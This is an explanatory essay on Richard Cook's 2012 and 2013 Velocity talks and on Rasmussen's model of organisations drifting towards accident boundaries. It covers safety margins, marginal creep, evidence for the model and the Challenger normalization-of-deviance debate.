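# Richard Cook's 2013 Velocity talk on resilience in complex adaptive systems

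## What was the 2013 talk, and how did it differ from Cook's talk of 2012?

"Resilience in Complex Adaptive Systems: Operating at the Edge of Failure" is a 19-minute talk that Richard I. Cook, an American anaesthetist and safety researcher, gave to software engineers in New York in October 2013. He gave it at Velocity, a conference on website speed and reliability run by the technical publisher O'Reilly. Cook wanted to explain why hospitals, power plants and large websites run so close to failure, and why they still fail less often than expected. He used a diagram by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, which shows a system as a point moving between three limits: cost, workload, and a boundary beyond which accidents happen.

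Cook had already given a talk titled "How Complex Systems Fail" at Velocity in California in June 2012. The two talks address the same question and share some phrasing, and even people close to Cook have confused them.

### From the operating room to web operations

After a degree that combined physics with urban planning, Cook worked as a software engineer at Control Data Corporation. He chose medical school in 1980 partly because he expected computers to become useful in clinical work. Three of his colleagues describe this in *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022), an obituary from Adaptive Capacity Labs, the consulting firm he co-founded late in life. From 1987, at Ohio State University, he studied how people and computers perform when something goes wrong during an operation.

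A case from 1992 illustrates that work. Cook got a call that something interesting was happening in an operating room, and found a computerised infusion device (a machine that feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate) delivering medication while it appeared to be switched off. The anaesthesia team had acted quickly, so the drug was running into a garbage can. Over the next 48 hours Cook built an apparatus to show what the device was doing behind its interface, which exposed a series of design problems. He returned to both the poor design and the team's quick response in his later writing. He later moved to the University of Chicago, and in 2012 became professor of healthcare systems safety at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, the post he held at the time of both Velocity talks.

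Cook's best-known piece of writing is *How Complex Systems Fail*, a four-page treatise from 1998 that makes eighteen numbered points. Cook argues that transport, healthcare and power generation are hazardous by nature, so people surround them with defences such as backup equipment, training, rules and certification. These defences mostly work, so a catastrophe requires several small faults to combine, none of them enough to cause it alone. Such faults are always present, because removing them all would cost too much and it is hard to see beforehand how they might contribute to an accident. Cook concludes that an accident has no single "root cause", and that investigators who name one are meeting a social need to blame somebody. Because investigators know how things ended, they also overestimate how visible the danger was at the time, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

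The later points are about the people who run the system. They have to make the product and prevent accidents at the same time, though outsiders tend to notice only the production until there is a disaster, and then only the safety. They also adapt the system, for example by moving scarce resources to where they expect heavy demand, or by preparing a way to retreat if a step goes wrong. In Cook's view, this work creates safety. To do it well, they need some experience of the "edge of the envelope", the region where performance starts to deteriorate and becomes hard to predict or recover. Cook cites almost nothing in support. The treatise summarizes what he had learned from studying cases, and readers have mostly judged it by whether it matches their own experience.

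Cook calls these people (the anaesthetist, the pilot, the engineer on call) the sharp end of the system. The blunt end consists of the managers and institutions that set their resources and rules. Cook (2015) adds in *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, a pair of annotated diagrams, that the blunt end also creates conflicts that the sharp end has to deal with. Other conflicts come from the work itself. An anaesthetist protecting a patient's heart wants the blood pressure low, to reduce the heart's work, but also high, to keep it supplied with oxygen. Meanwhile, the hospital wants lower costs and a faster turnover of patients. Cook says in the treatise that organisations are often deliberately vague about how to rank such demands, so somebody at the sharp end decides by acting.

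None of the eighteen points mentions websites. The treatise reached web engineers largely through John Allspaw, who later became chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy and helped to organise Velocity. On 12 November 2009, in a post on his blog Kitchen Soap titled *How Complex Systems Fail*, Allspaw recommended it as required reading for anyone in the industry. He expected some resistance to Cook's criticism of root causes, since web companies routinely hold a "post-mortem" after an outage to find the cause. Allspaw still defended the "5 Whys", a method of asking "why?" repeatedly until a cause emerges, but later added a note withdrawing the defence.

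Allspaw then persuaded Cook to let him reprint the treatise in *Web Operations*, a book he edited with Jesse Robbins, published in June 2010. Allspaw recalls in his introduction to the chapter, Allspaw and Cook (2010), *How Complex Systems Fail*, that when he first read the piece he was convinced Cook had written it specifically for web operations. Cook had not, but he did add some material on the field for the book, as Allspaw mentioned in a comment on Schneier (2013), *How Complex Systems Fail*, a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier.

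### What Cook said in 2012

O'Reilly's programme lists Cook's 2012 talk on the second day of Velocity, and the patient-safety site pslhub dates it to 27 June. It lasted about half an hour. Although the talk had the same title as his treatise, Cook introduced it as "How Complex Systems Don't Fail", according to Vinson's *How Complex Systems (don't) Fail*. The fullest written account, *Resiliency is the New Normal* on High Scalability, a blog about large websites, also focuses on why systems do not fail more often. Cook said it was surprising that there are so few accidents, given how badly behaved the world is.

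His main example was a hospital that replaced all its pumps together. A year later, a fifth of them failed at once. The manufacturer's software contained an upgrade date one year ahead, after which any pump without the upgrade would stop accepting new commands. Each step had seemed fine to the people who took it. The case fits the treatise well, because the mass failure required both the hidden date and the decision to buy every pump together. If the hospital had staggered its purchases, the same flaw would have affected only a few pumps at a time.

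Based on such cases, Cook distinguished between the system as imagined and the system as found. Designers imagine a system through charts such as state-transition diagrams, which show the conditions a machine can be in and the steps between them, and fault trees, which show which combinations of component failures would cause a given accident. The systems in these charts are static and predictable. Operators find equipment that does not work as advertised, users who email enormous files, staff and technology that keep changing, and maintenance that never stops. The system they find is predictable only statistically.

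The same gap underlies Cook's contrast between the reliability engineers design for and the resilience they want, which viewers seem to have remembered best. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Pendleton, 2013), an engineer's notes on the video, gives nearly the same two lists as High Scalability. The reliability list contains stiff boundaries between components, layers, redundancy (spare parts that can take over), defence in depth, assurance and accountability. The resilience list contains the abilities to withstand brief disturbances, recover swiftly and smoothly, sacrifice lesser goals for higher ones, recognise and respond to abnormal situations, and adapt to change. In High Scalability's version, the abnormal situations include ones nobody considered at design time.

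That last clause seems to be the most important. Redundancy protects against failures that the designer anticipated and that affect one part at a time. A spare for every pump would not have helped a hospital if the spares had come in the same delivery with the same software. Somebody on the ward would still have had to notice the problem and find another way to give the drug. So reliability and resilience are not simply two words for robustness. Redundancy is still useful, though, because operators need some slack to improvise, and spare equipment is one form of it.

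Most of Cook's advice in 2012 was about giving operators the means to improvise:

- Designers should treat maintenance as continuous and build it into the design.
- They should expose the controls to operators, who will be the only people available at three in the morning.
- They should mark the system's "lift points", as makers of heavy machinery do, so that others can later move or replace parts of it.
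- They should show operators enough of the system's state to let them work out in their heads what an action would do.

Cook wanted companies to trust operators with "the keys" and to make resilience the first priority in designing the next generation of systems. He was bluntest about programmers' habit of hiding a component's workings behind a simple interface. In a passage catwell transcribed within a week of the talk (*Richard Cook (on resilience of complex systems)*, 2012), Cook calls the idea of such black boxes "a deep mistake", because people cannot reason about how a system is working without knowing what is inside.

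High Scalability objected to this part, and repeated the objection in a shorter post, *Designing for Resiliency will be so 2013*. It argued that teams build and understand complex systems a piece at a time, so developers cannot provide the clear view of the whole that Cook was asking for. The objection is fair against a demand for complete openness, but weaker against the claim that operators need to see more than they do now. Cook later came close to High Scalability's position. In a London talk, *Working at the Center of the Cyclone*, Cook (2018) told engineers that their mental models of a system are always incomplete, and that they only ever see representations of it on a screen.

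### What changed in 2013

Cook gave the second talk in October 2013, at the Velocity conference in New York. Miller (2013), a news report published in *The Experience* on 21 October, describes it as part of the previous week's conference there, and O'Reilly lists it among the keynotes in its video compilation of that conference. Allspaw mistakenly dates the talk to 2012 in a thread, but the words he quotes from it also appear in Miller's report.

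Cook gave the talk while HealthCare.gov, the US government's new online insurance marketplace, was failing in public. The site had opened at the start of October, but many users could not reach it and others could not enrol. Miller framed the whole report around these problems. Cook said that people stop worrying about money during failures of this kind. Everybody says "I don't care what it costs, get it back up!", and for a while they mean it. But he thought that accidents and downtime rarely weaken the habit of running systems at the edge for long.

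Fishman, who attended the conference, reports in *The Next Frontiers* that Cook opened by arguing that resilience matters because lives depend on it, with quick examples from medicine, public safety, energy, transport and the military. Cook told the engineers that web applications were becoming business-critical, meaning that a company cannot operate without them, and that in time "all of your systems will become safety critical," meaning that people can come to harm when they fail.

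Many in the audience would not have thought of their work like that. Two years earlier Allspaw had urged web engineers to study safety research while conceding, in Kitchen Soap's *Resilience Engineering*, that "accidents in our field don't actually harm or kill people". Pendleton, writing about the 2012 talk, was thankful that the systems he worked on came nowhere near the ones Cook studied. The 2013 claim contradicts both of them, at least as a forecast. Neither Miller nor Fishman reports any evidence for it beyond the examples, and "all" is surely too strong, since plenty of websites could go down for a day without putting anyone at risk. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that hospitals and emergency services come to rely on general-purpose software whose makers never set out to build safety equipment. That claim is enough for Cook's purpose of getting web engineers to listen to an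 anaesthetist.

The 2013 title also added the term "complex adaptive systems", which Cook uses for systems of many interacting people and machines that change in response to the pressures on them. In his 2018 London talk, he treated complexity and change as synonyms, arguing that anything complex keeps changing and anything that keeps changing becomes complex. "Adaptive" covers change on timescales from seconds to decades. A practitioner quickly switches from one well-rehearsed routine to another as conditions shift. More slowly, an organisation trains replacements for experts who leave, or finds ways to keep a system useful years after its designers' assumptions have gone out of date. Adaptation is not always good. Cook said in New York that when an improvement or new technology arrives, "we stretch it", and the system is soon running at full capacity again.

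In both talks Cook asked why complex systems work at all. He told the engineers in New York in 2013 that the amazing thing about their system was that "it's up at all". Both times he credited the people who run the system, with slightly different lists of four activities that make up resilience. The talks differed mainly in where he said the danger comes from. In 2012 it was surprise, the endless supply of situations that designers had not imagined. The 2013 talk instead described ordinary pressures to save money and effort, which are reasonable in themselves but push a system towards its accident limit even when nothing surprising happens. Operators in the 2013 version therefore hold the system back from that limit, as well as making up for what the design leaves out, as they did in the 2012 version.

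The 2013 account casts doubt on the 2012 advice. If organisations use up every improvement by running the system harder, they can use up better controls and clearer displays too, and end up with a more capable system that is as close to failure as before. Cook does not seem to have drawn that conclusion about his own recommendations. The reports of the New York talk record a way of seeing the problem and a warning about the future, but no list of design advice like the one from 2012.

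The central device also changed, from paired lists to Rasmussen's diagram. In *The Operations Gradient*, a response to the lecture, Brooker (2014), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says that the model takes up most of it. He does not give the lecture's title, and the line he quotes about there being so few accidents would fit either year, but the weight he puts on Rasmussen fits only the accounts of 2013. The Velocity audience probably first saw the diagram in New York, since High Scalability's long summary of the 2012 talk names three kinds of diagram, none of them Rasmussen's, and Pendleton and Vinson do not mention it either. The diagram was not new to Cook. Rasmussen had published the original in 1997, and the two figures in Fishman's report come from "Going Solid", a 2005 paper by Cook and Rasmussen. The treatise of 1998 already describes people working to keep a system "within the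 boundaries of tolerable performance".

The New York audience seems to have been impressed and somewhat overwhelmed. Miller called the talk one of the highlights of the conference, while Fishman described a "befuddled and slack-jawed" crowd as Cook went through the theory at great speed. O'Reilly put it first after the introduction in *Embracing Risk & Failure* (2014), a video collection of highly rated Velocity sessions. Years later, a software tester whose team watched the talk for a book club found the visual model "extremely appealing" and redrew the diagram for a blog post, *everybody flirts* (2019). The 2012 talk was also received enthusiastically. Two days after the event, High Scalability's *Stuff The Internet Says On Scalability For June 29, 2012* (2012) labelled it "Must See TV". After Cook's death, the *In Memoriam* from his professional society, the Human Factors and Ergonomics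 Society, listed the 2012 talk, but not the 2013 one, among his most notable contributions, together with the book *Behind Human Error*.

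## Why do systems drift towards failure?

Rasmussen's diagram maps all the states a system could be in. A moving point, called the operating point, marks the system's state at a given moment. In a hospital, it would move when a ward fills up, two nurses call in sick, or a surgeon adds a patient to the end of the day's list.

Cook (2015), in *Second stories*, a set of annotated slides for an air traffic control conference, explains what it means to cross each of the three limits. A system that crosses the economic boundary stops because it costs too much to run, and the company goes out of business. A system that crosses the workload boundary stops because its people have collapsed. A system that crosses the third limit fails at its purpose. Rasmussen called this third limit the boundary of acceptable performance. Cook relabels it the accident boundary, which is easier to picture but a little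 narrower, since a hospital's care can become unacceptable over several years without any event that people would call an accident.

### How two pressures add up

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) traces the drift to the freedom that every job leaves workers. Instructions cannot cover every circumstance, and the people who write them often think about one task at a time while the worker is handling several. In practice, nobody follows them to the letter, so civil servants can strike simply by working according to the rules.

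Workers fill the gaps by trying things out. Rasmussen compares the resulting variation to the random Brownian motion of gas molecules. Random variation alone would not move the operating point in any consistent direction, but people keep some variations and drop others. A nurse who finds a shortcut that saves ten minutes will probably use it again, and a manager will notice that a ward got by with one fewer nurse. Rasmussen calls these two steady pressures the effort gradient and the cost gradient.

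In the usual drawing, the accident boundary is on the left, the economic boundary at the upper right and the workload boundary at the lower right. Pressure to save money pushes the system's operating point down and to the left, while pressure to save effort pushes it up and to the left. The two often conflict, since cutting staff saves money but makes more work for those who remain. This cancels some of the vertical movement, but the leftward movements add together, so the point drifts towards the accident boundary even if nobody wants less safety.

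Rasmussen thought that growing danger often doesn't push the operating point back as it nears an accident, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. If somebody skips a check and the other layers hold, nothing visible happens, and the skipped check looks like a pure saving. How much one person can safely skip also depends on which defences people in other departments have already given up.

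Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. His chart of the decisions behind the accident includes a shipyard that added heavy equipment, trucking companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles, and managers who allowed too many passengers and pushed to save time. Each was trying to save money or time in their own part of the operation, and none could see the whole system. He argues that the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl show the same "systematic migration" towards an accident.

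"Demonstrate" seems too strong. All four cases are disasters, and there are no court reports on companies that faced the same pressures without an accident to compare them with. Court reports are also open to the hindsight bias that Cook warns about in his treatise. The cases show that drift can precede a disaster, but not how often pressure produces drift or how often drift leads to disaster.

Cook's reasoning also has a gap. He says the pressure to move away from the economic and workload boundaries is greatest close to them. If so, the drift should weaken as the operating point moves away, and might stop well short of an accident. A profitable company with rested staff has less reason to cut corners.

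A law that Cook took from the organisational researcher Larry Hirschhorn could explain why the pressure persists. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) quote it near the start of *Going solid*: "every system always operates at its capacity", because people stretch it as soon as some improvement arrives. The remark about stretching that Miller reports from New York is almost word for word Hirschhorn's. Cook's medical example is that surgeons now routinely operate on people who would have been too old or too sick twenty years earlier. Better techniques have made more surgery possible, and some of the added safety has gone into treating riskier patients, which may well be a good use of it.

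Rasmussen found a similar pattern in road traffic, where studies suggested that people's adaptations had offset the benefits of anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths. He added that an improvement can make things worse if it leaves people less room to recover once they start to lose control.

Hirschhorn's law explains why the drift might continue after a system has moved away from its economic limit. Managers come to expect at least what they once considered a good year, so the economic boundary moves too. The law is false if taken literally, though. Cook and Rasmussen say that hospitals usually have some slack, which lets one unit absorb another's overflow.

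### Why the pushes back fade

Some pressures, which Rasmussen and Cook call counter-gradients, push the operating point away from the accident boundary. Cook's slides cover three. New rules push the point back towards higher cost and effort, but the pressures to reduce both remain, so the point begins to slide again. A recent accident has a much larger effect, which fades as the memory recedes. Later, the accident may add to the economic pressure as the organisation tries to make up its losses. The third is safety campaigns. Cook thinks their posters and slogans barely move the point, and that managers use them mainly to give the impression that the organisation values safety. Rasmussen had a more favourable view, and thought campaigns could maintain the margin for as long as somebody kept them up.

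In each case, Cook's reason is that the pressures on cost and workload are permanent but the counter-gradients are temporary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the operating point is 10 units from the accident boundary and drifts 0.2 units closer each week. It reaches the boundary in 50 weeks. A single push back of 4 units delays that by 20 weeks, so someone would have to repeat the push every 20 weeks to keep the system where it is. A campaign that halves the drift for 20 weeks and then lapses prevents only 2 units of drift, a delay of 10 weeks.

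Brownian motion makes the date much less certain. If the point also takes a random step of about one unit in either direction each week, roughly one system in five will hit the boundary by week 25, while others will last well beyond week 50. Two organisations under identical pressure could therefore have very different safety records through luck alone.

Cook's claim that all counter-gradients are temporary seems too strong. An inspectorate with its own budget and legal powers can keep pushing for safety long after people have forgotten the last accident. Cook and Rasmussen describe organisations that deliberately keep the movements of their operating point small, and note that these are usually closely regulated, as US airlines and nuclear plants are. Regulation can weaken too, but not necessarily as quickly as the effect of a poster campaign.

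### Has anyone located the operating point?

Cook and Rasmussen call the model "descriptive rather than normative", meaning that it represents how systems behave and does not prescribe how to run them. To check the model, a researcher would need to know where a real system's operating point is, but in 2005 they found little or no work on locating the point or tracking its movement. The diagram has no units, and in their view only accidents reveal the position of the accident boundary unambiguously. Rasmussen thought engineers could work out the safe limits of a tightly designed installation, such as a power plant, in advance, but he considered this an open research problem for less structured work.

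A system may not have a single operating point. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) notes that the diagram looks like a state space, in which one point represents the condition of the whole system. But much of Rasmussen's 1997 argument is about many people adapting separately, each within limits that depend on what the others do.

Morrison and Wears built a computer model of the drift in *Modeling Rasmussen's dynamic modeling problem* (2021). Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues describe how it worked in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (2022). Morrison and Wears merged the economic and workload boundaries into one and reduced the map to a single vertical line, with greater safety at the top. They also let the efficiency boundary move. When the simulated organisation ran more cheaply without an accident, it came to expect that performance, which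 increased the pressure to run more cheaply still. This feedback loop is close to Hirschhorn's law.

The simulated organisation drifted towards the accident boundary and repeatedly ran past its own safety margin, much as Rasmussen had described. So his verbal account is at least coherent, and its assumptions are enough to produce the drift. But the simulation used no real data, so it cannot show whether real organisations satisfy those assumptions.

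Nizar and colleagues extended the model to shipping companies, again treating workload separately. They ran one version in which managers on shore could see only some of the crew's shortcuts and another in which they could see them all, 100 times each. Over 15 simulated years, companies averaged 13.1 accidents when managers saw some of the shortcuts and 7.8 when they saw all of them. This 41% reduction is not an estimate for a real fleet, because the model's units are arbitrary and it used no shipping records.

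In *Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety*, Williams (2011), a former hospital chief executive, applied the diagram to hospitals. Williams studied two NHS hospitals in England during consecutive winter months, when demand for beds was high, using interviews, observation, documents and a questionnaire. For a third case, Williams used existing evidence on the patient safety failures at the Mid Staffordshire trust.

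Williams added a fourth boundary, for government targets, because Rasmussen's three were not enough for this setting. The pressures became visible during an outbreak of norovirus, a contagious stomach bug. The responses included opening extra beds, placing more medical patients on other specialties' wards and keeping patients moving through the emergency department, while trying not to cancel planned operations. Williams concluded that hospitals show five patterns of behaviour: safe practice, drift, a tip towards failure, collapse, and a transition towards failure. Overcrowding made matters worse because problems became self-reinforcing, and staff came to see lower standards as normal.

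This is better evidence than the simulations, since Williams watched real hospitals trade one pressure against another, but it complicates the model. Drift is only one of the five patterns, and a full hospital can become dangerous quite suddenly, a change Cook and Rasmussen call "going solid". The fourth boundary also makes the direction of movement less predictable, because a target for shorter waits may push a crowded hospital towards an accident, while a target for fewer infections could push it away. If researchers can add a boundary whenever three do not fit, it becomes difficult to find a case that contradicts the diagram.

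Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to quantify the point. The test system was a demonstration online shop whose programs retry failed calls to one another. In eight recorded runs, 667 calls succeeded on the third attempt after failing twice. The retries rescued those requests but added work elsewhere, as in Rasmussen's account of local adaptation.

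Krasnovsky defined the operating point as the mix of first attempts and retries across two kinds of request, and the boundary as a maximum share of retries. At one moment in each of two runs, 20 of the 120 attempts to read the product catalogue were retries, or 16.7%, well below the limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, a difference that a snapshot would not show. When Krasnovsky then lowered the limits to 20%, the calculated distance to the nearest limit in the direction the system was moving fell from 1.39 to 0.19, although the running software had not changed.

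So an operating point can be tracked once somebody has decided what to count, and that decision can affect how early a change is detected. In a separate experiment on shifts in processor use, a monitor that compared ratios detected the change earlier than one that used raw shares in 207 of 250 pairs of runs, and later in three. But Krasnovsky did not measure the organisational pressures, and the retry limits were administrative ones with no established link to a service failure. The study therefore tracks movement towards a declared limit, but does not establish what drives a real organisation or where its accident boundary is.

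### Using the diagram without measuring it

Practitioners have found uses for the diagram anyway. In the conference talk *Defence at the Boundary of Acceptable Performance*, Hatch (2024), an engineering manager at LinkedIn, applies it to large technology companies. He treats layoffs and budget cuts as the way a company stays within its economic boundary. He argues that pushing people to exhaustion at the workload boundary then makes the system less safe and eventually less profitable. If he is right, the boundaries are less independent than they look in the diagram, and cuts can move a company back towards the economic failure it was trying to avoid.

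Hatch also presents the model as the theory behind chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in a system to learn how it responds. Netflix was already doing this with a tool called Chaos Monkey when Cook spoke in New York, as Miller mentioned at the time. Controlled failures partly solve the problem that only accidents reveal the accident boundary, at least for the kinds of failure that engineers think to cause.

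Sara Lind, a human factors consultant, describes a 2024 case from the nuclear industry in *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety*, a Lund University conference collection edited by Woltjer and Bergström (2026). An organisation planned to manage more than 90 separate tasks as twenty-odd processes, and promised that staff would not be doing more, "only more together". Lind tried to match each risk to the boundary it threatened, treating the planned safeguards as counter-gradients. This proved "highly subjective and difficult", so she settled for judging whether the organisation had a plan for dealing with problems as they arose.

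The diagram was more useful for challenging the promise. Even if the tasks stayed the same, people would need time and concentration to learn the new arrangements, which would push the organisation towards its workload boundary. Lind recommended cutting non-essential activities during the change and watching for tasks that drifted from their written descriptions. She credits the model with giving people words to describe what was happening, but she does not report whether the predicted overload occurred.

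### What would count against the model?

The model is too easy to fit to any outcome. An accident can be explained by drift to the boundary, and the absence of one by greater distance from it or luck. To test the model fairly, researchers would choose a measure of that distance beforehand, such as the backlog of overdue maintenance or the share of understaffed shifts. They would then follow many organisations for years, including those that never have an accident.

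If these measures stayed flat under heavy cost and workload pressure, with no continuing safety effort to explain it, that would count against the model. New rules that kept working after everyone stopped enforcing them would count against Cook's account of counter-gradients. Accidents without any previous drift would only show that the model doesn't cover every accident. The hospital pumps in Cook's 2012 talk are probably an example, since nobody had gradually let standards slip.

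Some evidence counts against the strongest version, in which people use up every safety gain. In the collection edited by Woltjer and Bergström, the diving safety specialist Gareth Lock cites figures for parachuting in the United States, where deaths fell from 14.4 per 100,000 jumps in 1961 to 0.23 in 2024. Jumpers may have used some of the improvement to attempt harder jumps, but they clearly did not use up all of it. Lock credits a stable public system for learning from incidents. Sport parachuting faces different pressures from a hospital, so the comparison is loose. Still, six decades of improvement fit Rasmussen's view better than Cook's. Rasmussen held that a counter-gradient works for as long as people maintain it, whereas Cook held that all of them fade.

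## Why does a safety margin not stop the drift?

Organisations try to prevent accidents by drawing a line some way short of the accident boundary and staying behind it. Cook calls this line the marginal boundary, and in New York he described it as "an imaginary line within the accident boundary", according to Miller. If the line stayed where it was and people respected it, pressure to save money and effort could push a system no further than the line. The margin often fails because, in Cook's explanation, people know where their own line is but not where the accident boundary is, so they keep moving the line.

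### What the margin consists of

In his 2015 slides, Cook describes the marginal boundary as a mixture of rules, professional judgements and shared understandings about what is acceptable. A hospital's might include a written limit on the number of patients per nurse and an unwritten agreement that nobody starts a long operation late in the day. The operating point constantly makes small movements that roughly cancel out over days or weeks. The organisation sets the marginal boundary far enough from the accident boundary that these movements are unlikely to cause an accident.

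In a handout from the same year, Cook defines an incident as crossing the marginal boundary and an accident, which is rare, as crossing the accident boundary. Incidents are common. When people notice that they have crossed the marginal boundary, they hurry to get back inside it, and Cook and Rasmussen say such episodes are often called near misses. The number of incidents depends partly on where the organisation has set the marginal boundary. If it moves that boundary closer to the accident boundary, some events that counted as incidents last year now count as normal work, and the number of incidents falls although the work is no safer.

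People know where the margin is because they drew it, but only accidents reveal the accident boundary, so the people running the safest systems have the least recent information about it. These systems also tend to run close to the margin because, as Cook and Rasmussen explain, staying far inside it takes more money or effort than an organisation will keep spending while nothing goes wrong.

### How the margin moves

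In Cook's account, ordinary work carries the operating point across the safety margin, and people pull it back. After this has happened enough times without harm, people begin to doubt that the area beyond the margin is dangerous. They decide that the margin was too cautious, and the organisation moves it closer to the accident boundary. That boundary has not moved, so a small movement of the operating point that would once have ended as a near miss may now end as an accident. Until an accident happens, the same reasoning can justify moving the margin again.

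Cook and Rasmussen call the repeated crossings "flirting with the margin", and they call the movement of the line marginal creep. Some crossings are unintentional, because people are unsure where the operating point is. Others are deliberate tests of whether the organisation needs the margin. Both reports of the New York talk mention the flirting. Brooker quotes Cook as saying that repeated success "leads us to believe that the margin is too conservative".

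A surgical case in Cook and Rasmussen looks like a late stage of this process, though they use it mainly to show how crowded hospitals behave. A patient would need an intensive care bed after an operation. None was free, but staff expected to transfer another patient out, and starting surgery on that kind of expectation had become routine. Once the first patient was under anaesthetic, the other deteriorated and could not leave, so the team cancelled the operation. Teams had presumably once waited for an empty bed as a matter of course. Each time a team started early and a bed became free, waiting would have looked more like a waste of operating time.

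The margin can also move inwards. A painful, well-publicised accident usually shifts it in a single step, and it creeps out again during the quiet years. Cook and Rasmussen add that some organisations, which safety researchers call high reliability organisations, keep their margins fairly fixed and have an accurate, shared idea of where they are operating. So margins tend to creep outwards, but they don't always. However, a fixed margin is part of what qualifies an organisation as high reliability, so the label does not explain how an organisation keeps its margin fixed.

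Moving the margin outwards is sometimes reasonable. New equipment may have made the old limit unnecessary, and Cook accepts that trying it out may be the only way to get the benefit. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than insisting on a very wide margin, which would probably erode unpredictably under pressure. But it is hard to tell whether a margin was too wide or the people who crossed it were lucky.

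### What a clean record can show

Cook says a safe system constantly runs experiments to find cheaper ways to work, although hardly anyone calls them experiments. He asks how many experiments it takes to produce an accident when the accident rate is one in a million.

If every run has the same independent chance *p* of an accident, the chance of getting through *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, it takes about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of at least one accident. A hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year would need about 300 years to reach that many.

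Suppose a manager relaxes a rule and then watches the next 10,000 runs. The chance of a clean record depends on the true accident rate:

| True accident rate | Chance of no accident in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

A clean record practically rules out a rate of one in a thousand. But it barely distinguishes between the rates in the first two rows, although the second is ten times the first. A manager who initially thought those two rates equally likely should be only 52% confident in the lower one after seeing the record.

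The evidence is often even weaker, because only runs beyond the old margin can show whether it was needed. If one run in fifty goes past the margin, 10,000 runs provide only 200 tests of it. If one in a thousand runs past the margin caused an accident, the organisation would still have an 82% chance of seeing none in those 200.

### Savings or safety?

People also disagree about what the unused part of the margin is for. In Cook's account, managers at the blunt end think the rules provide safety. If the system is running well inside the rules, they see money and labour the organisation could save. People at the sharp end think the unused margin itself makes them safe, because the operating point occasionally jumps a long way.

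A manager may see two empty beds on a ward as a cost that brings in no income, while a nurse sees room for two people from a road accident. Both are right, but the hospital saves money every month if it closes the beds and benefits from keeping them only when many patients arrive at once. Staff sometimes respond by hiding available beds. Cook and Rasmussen mention people claiming that an available bed is still being cleaned, and take such behaviour as a sign that groups disagree about how close the system is to its limits.

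The division between the sharp end and the blunt end seems too neat. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, as Rasmussen emphasised, so the sharp end uses up margin too. In the best-known case of people gradually accepting more danger, engineers and managers did so together.

### Was Challenger an example?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, which were meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of its booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at the company, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

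*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), summarises her long study of how NASA reached that point. Boosters had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then analysed it, found a local cause, fixed it and classed the risk as acceptable. Because most flights had no such damage, each case looked like a separate problem. Engineers judged new damage against what they had already accepted, so the amount they tolerated grew through steps that each seemed reasonable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

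Vaughan also found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even in actions that the presidential commission on the disaster had called violations. Later writers often use her phrase "normalization of deviance" more loosely, for staff who get used to cutting corners. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, includes omitted safety procedures among its examples. In Vaughan's account, the hardware deviated from what engineers had predicted, and the official review process approved each new limit. An inspector who checked only whether people were following procedures would have found little wrong.

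Fishman reports that in New York Cook used the idea of normalized deviance. In the 2015 slides, Cook credits Vaughan with the phrase and presents the outward movement of the margin as one way to interpret it. He adds in a note that "deviance" has a specific technical meaning in sociology, and that he does not agree that the Challenger accident is an example, though he gives no reason.

The remark about sociology suggests that he may have objected to the word "deviance". Sociologists usually call behaviour deviant when it breaks a group's norms, and Vaughan's engineers were following theirs. Or he may have doubted that everyone had come to see the damage as normal, since Thiokol's engineers argued against the launch. *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (Meiksins, 1997) raises a similar doubt about Vaughan's book but finds most of it persuasive. It was extremely unusual for the engineers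 to recommend against a launch without hard data, so they may have been more worried beforehand than they appeared. Vaughan seems to have had limited access to what went on inside Thiokol.

Neither objection, even if right, would make Challenger a poor fit for Cook's diagram. The official limit on acceptable damage moved outwards as shuttles kept returning safely, much as in Cook's sequence. His disagreement therefore seems to be only about the term, unless he had evidence that he left out.

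The same pressure does not always end in disaster. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compares NASA with the US air traffic control system, which has also been chronically underfunded by the government but has stayed safe. Vaughan points out one difference: the shuttle was experimental, whereas air traffic controllers work with standardised aircraft. The controllers presumably know much better where the accident boundary is.

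### Do backups and wider margins help?

Rasmussen expected layered defences to decay under cost pressure because they hide individual lapses. Eventually, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour is enough to trigger an accident. If that particular trigger were prevented, another would probably cause the accident.

Layered defences may give little warning as they fail. Suppose three independent layers each miss one hazard in a hundred, so together they miss one in a million. If one layer lapses completely, the combined miss rate rises to one in 10,000, but the organisation still has a 90% chance of getting through the next thousand hazards without an accident. If a second layer lapses, one hazard in a hundred gets through, and accidents will soon follow. On the diagram, Brooker says, layered defences turn the accident boundary from a line into a slope, and a system can slide a long way down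 it before an accident happens.

Rasmussen expected people to adapt to a wider safety margin as well. He drew on research into risk homeostasis, the theory that people try to keep the risk they perceive at a steady level and so behave less carefully when they feel safer. In his version, people respond to how close they feel to losing control, rather than to risk in the abstract. He also cited the traffic researcher Taylor, who observed that drivers speed up when the road becomes too easy and concluded that traffic safety is hard to improve beyond a certain limit.

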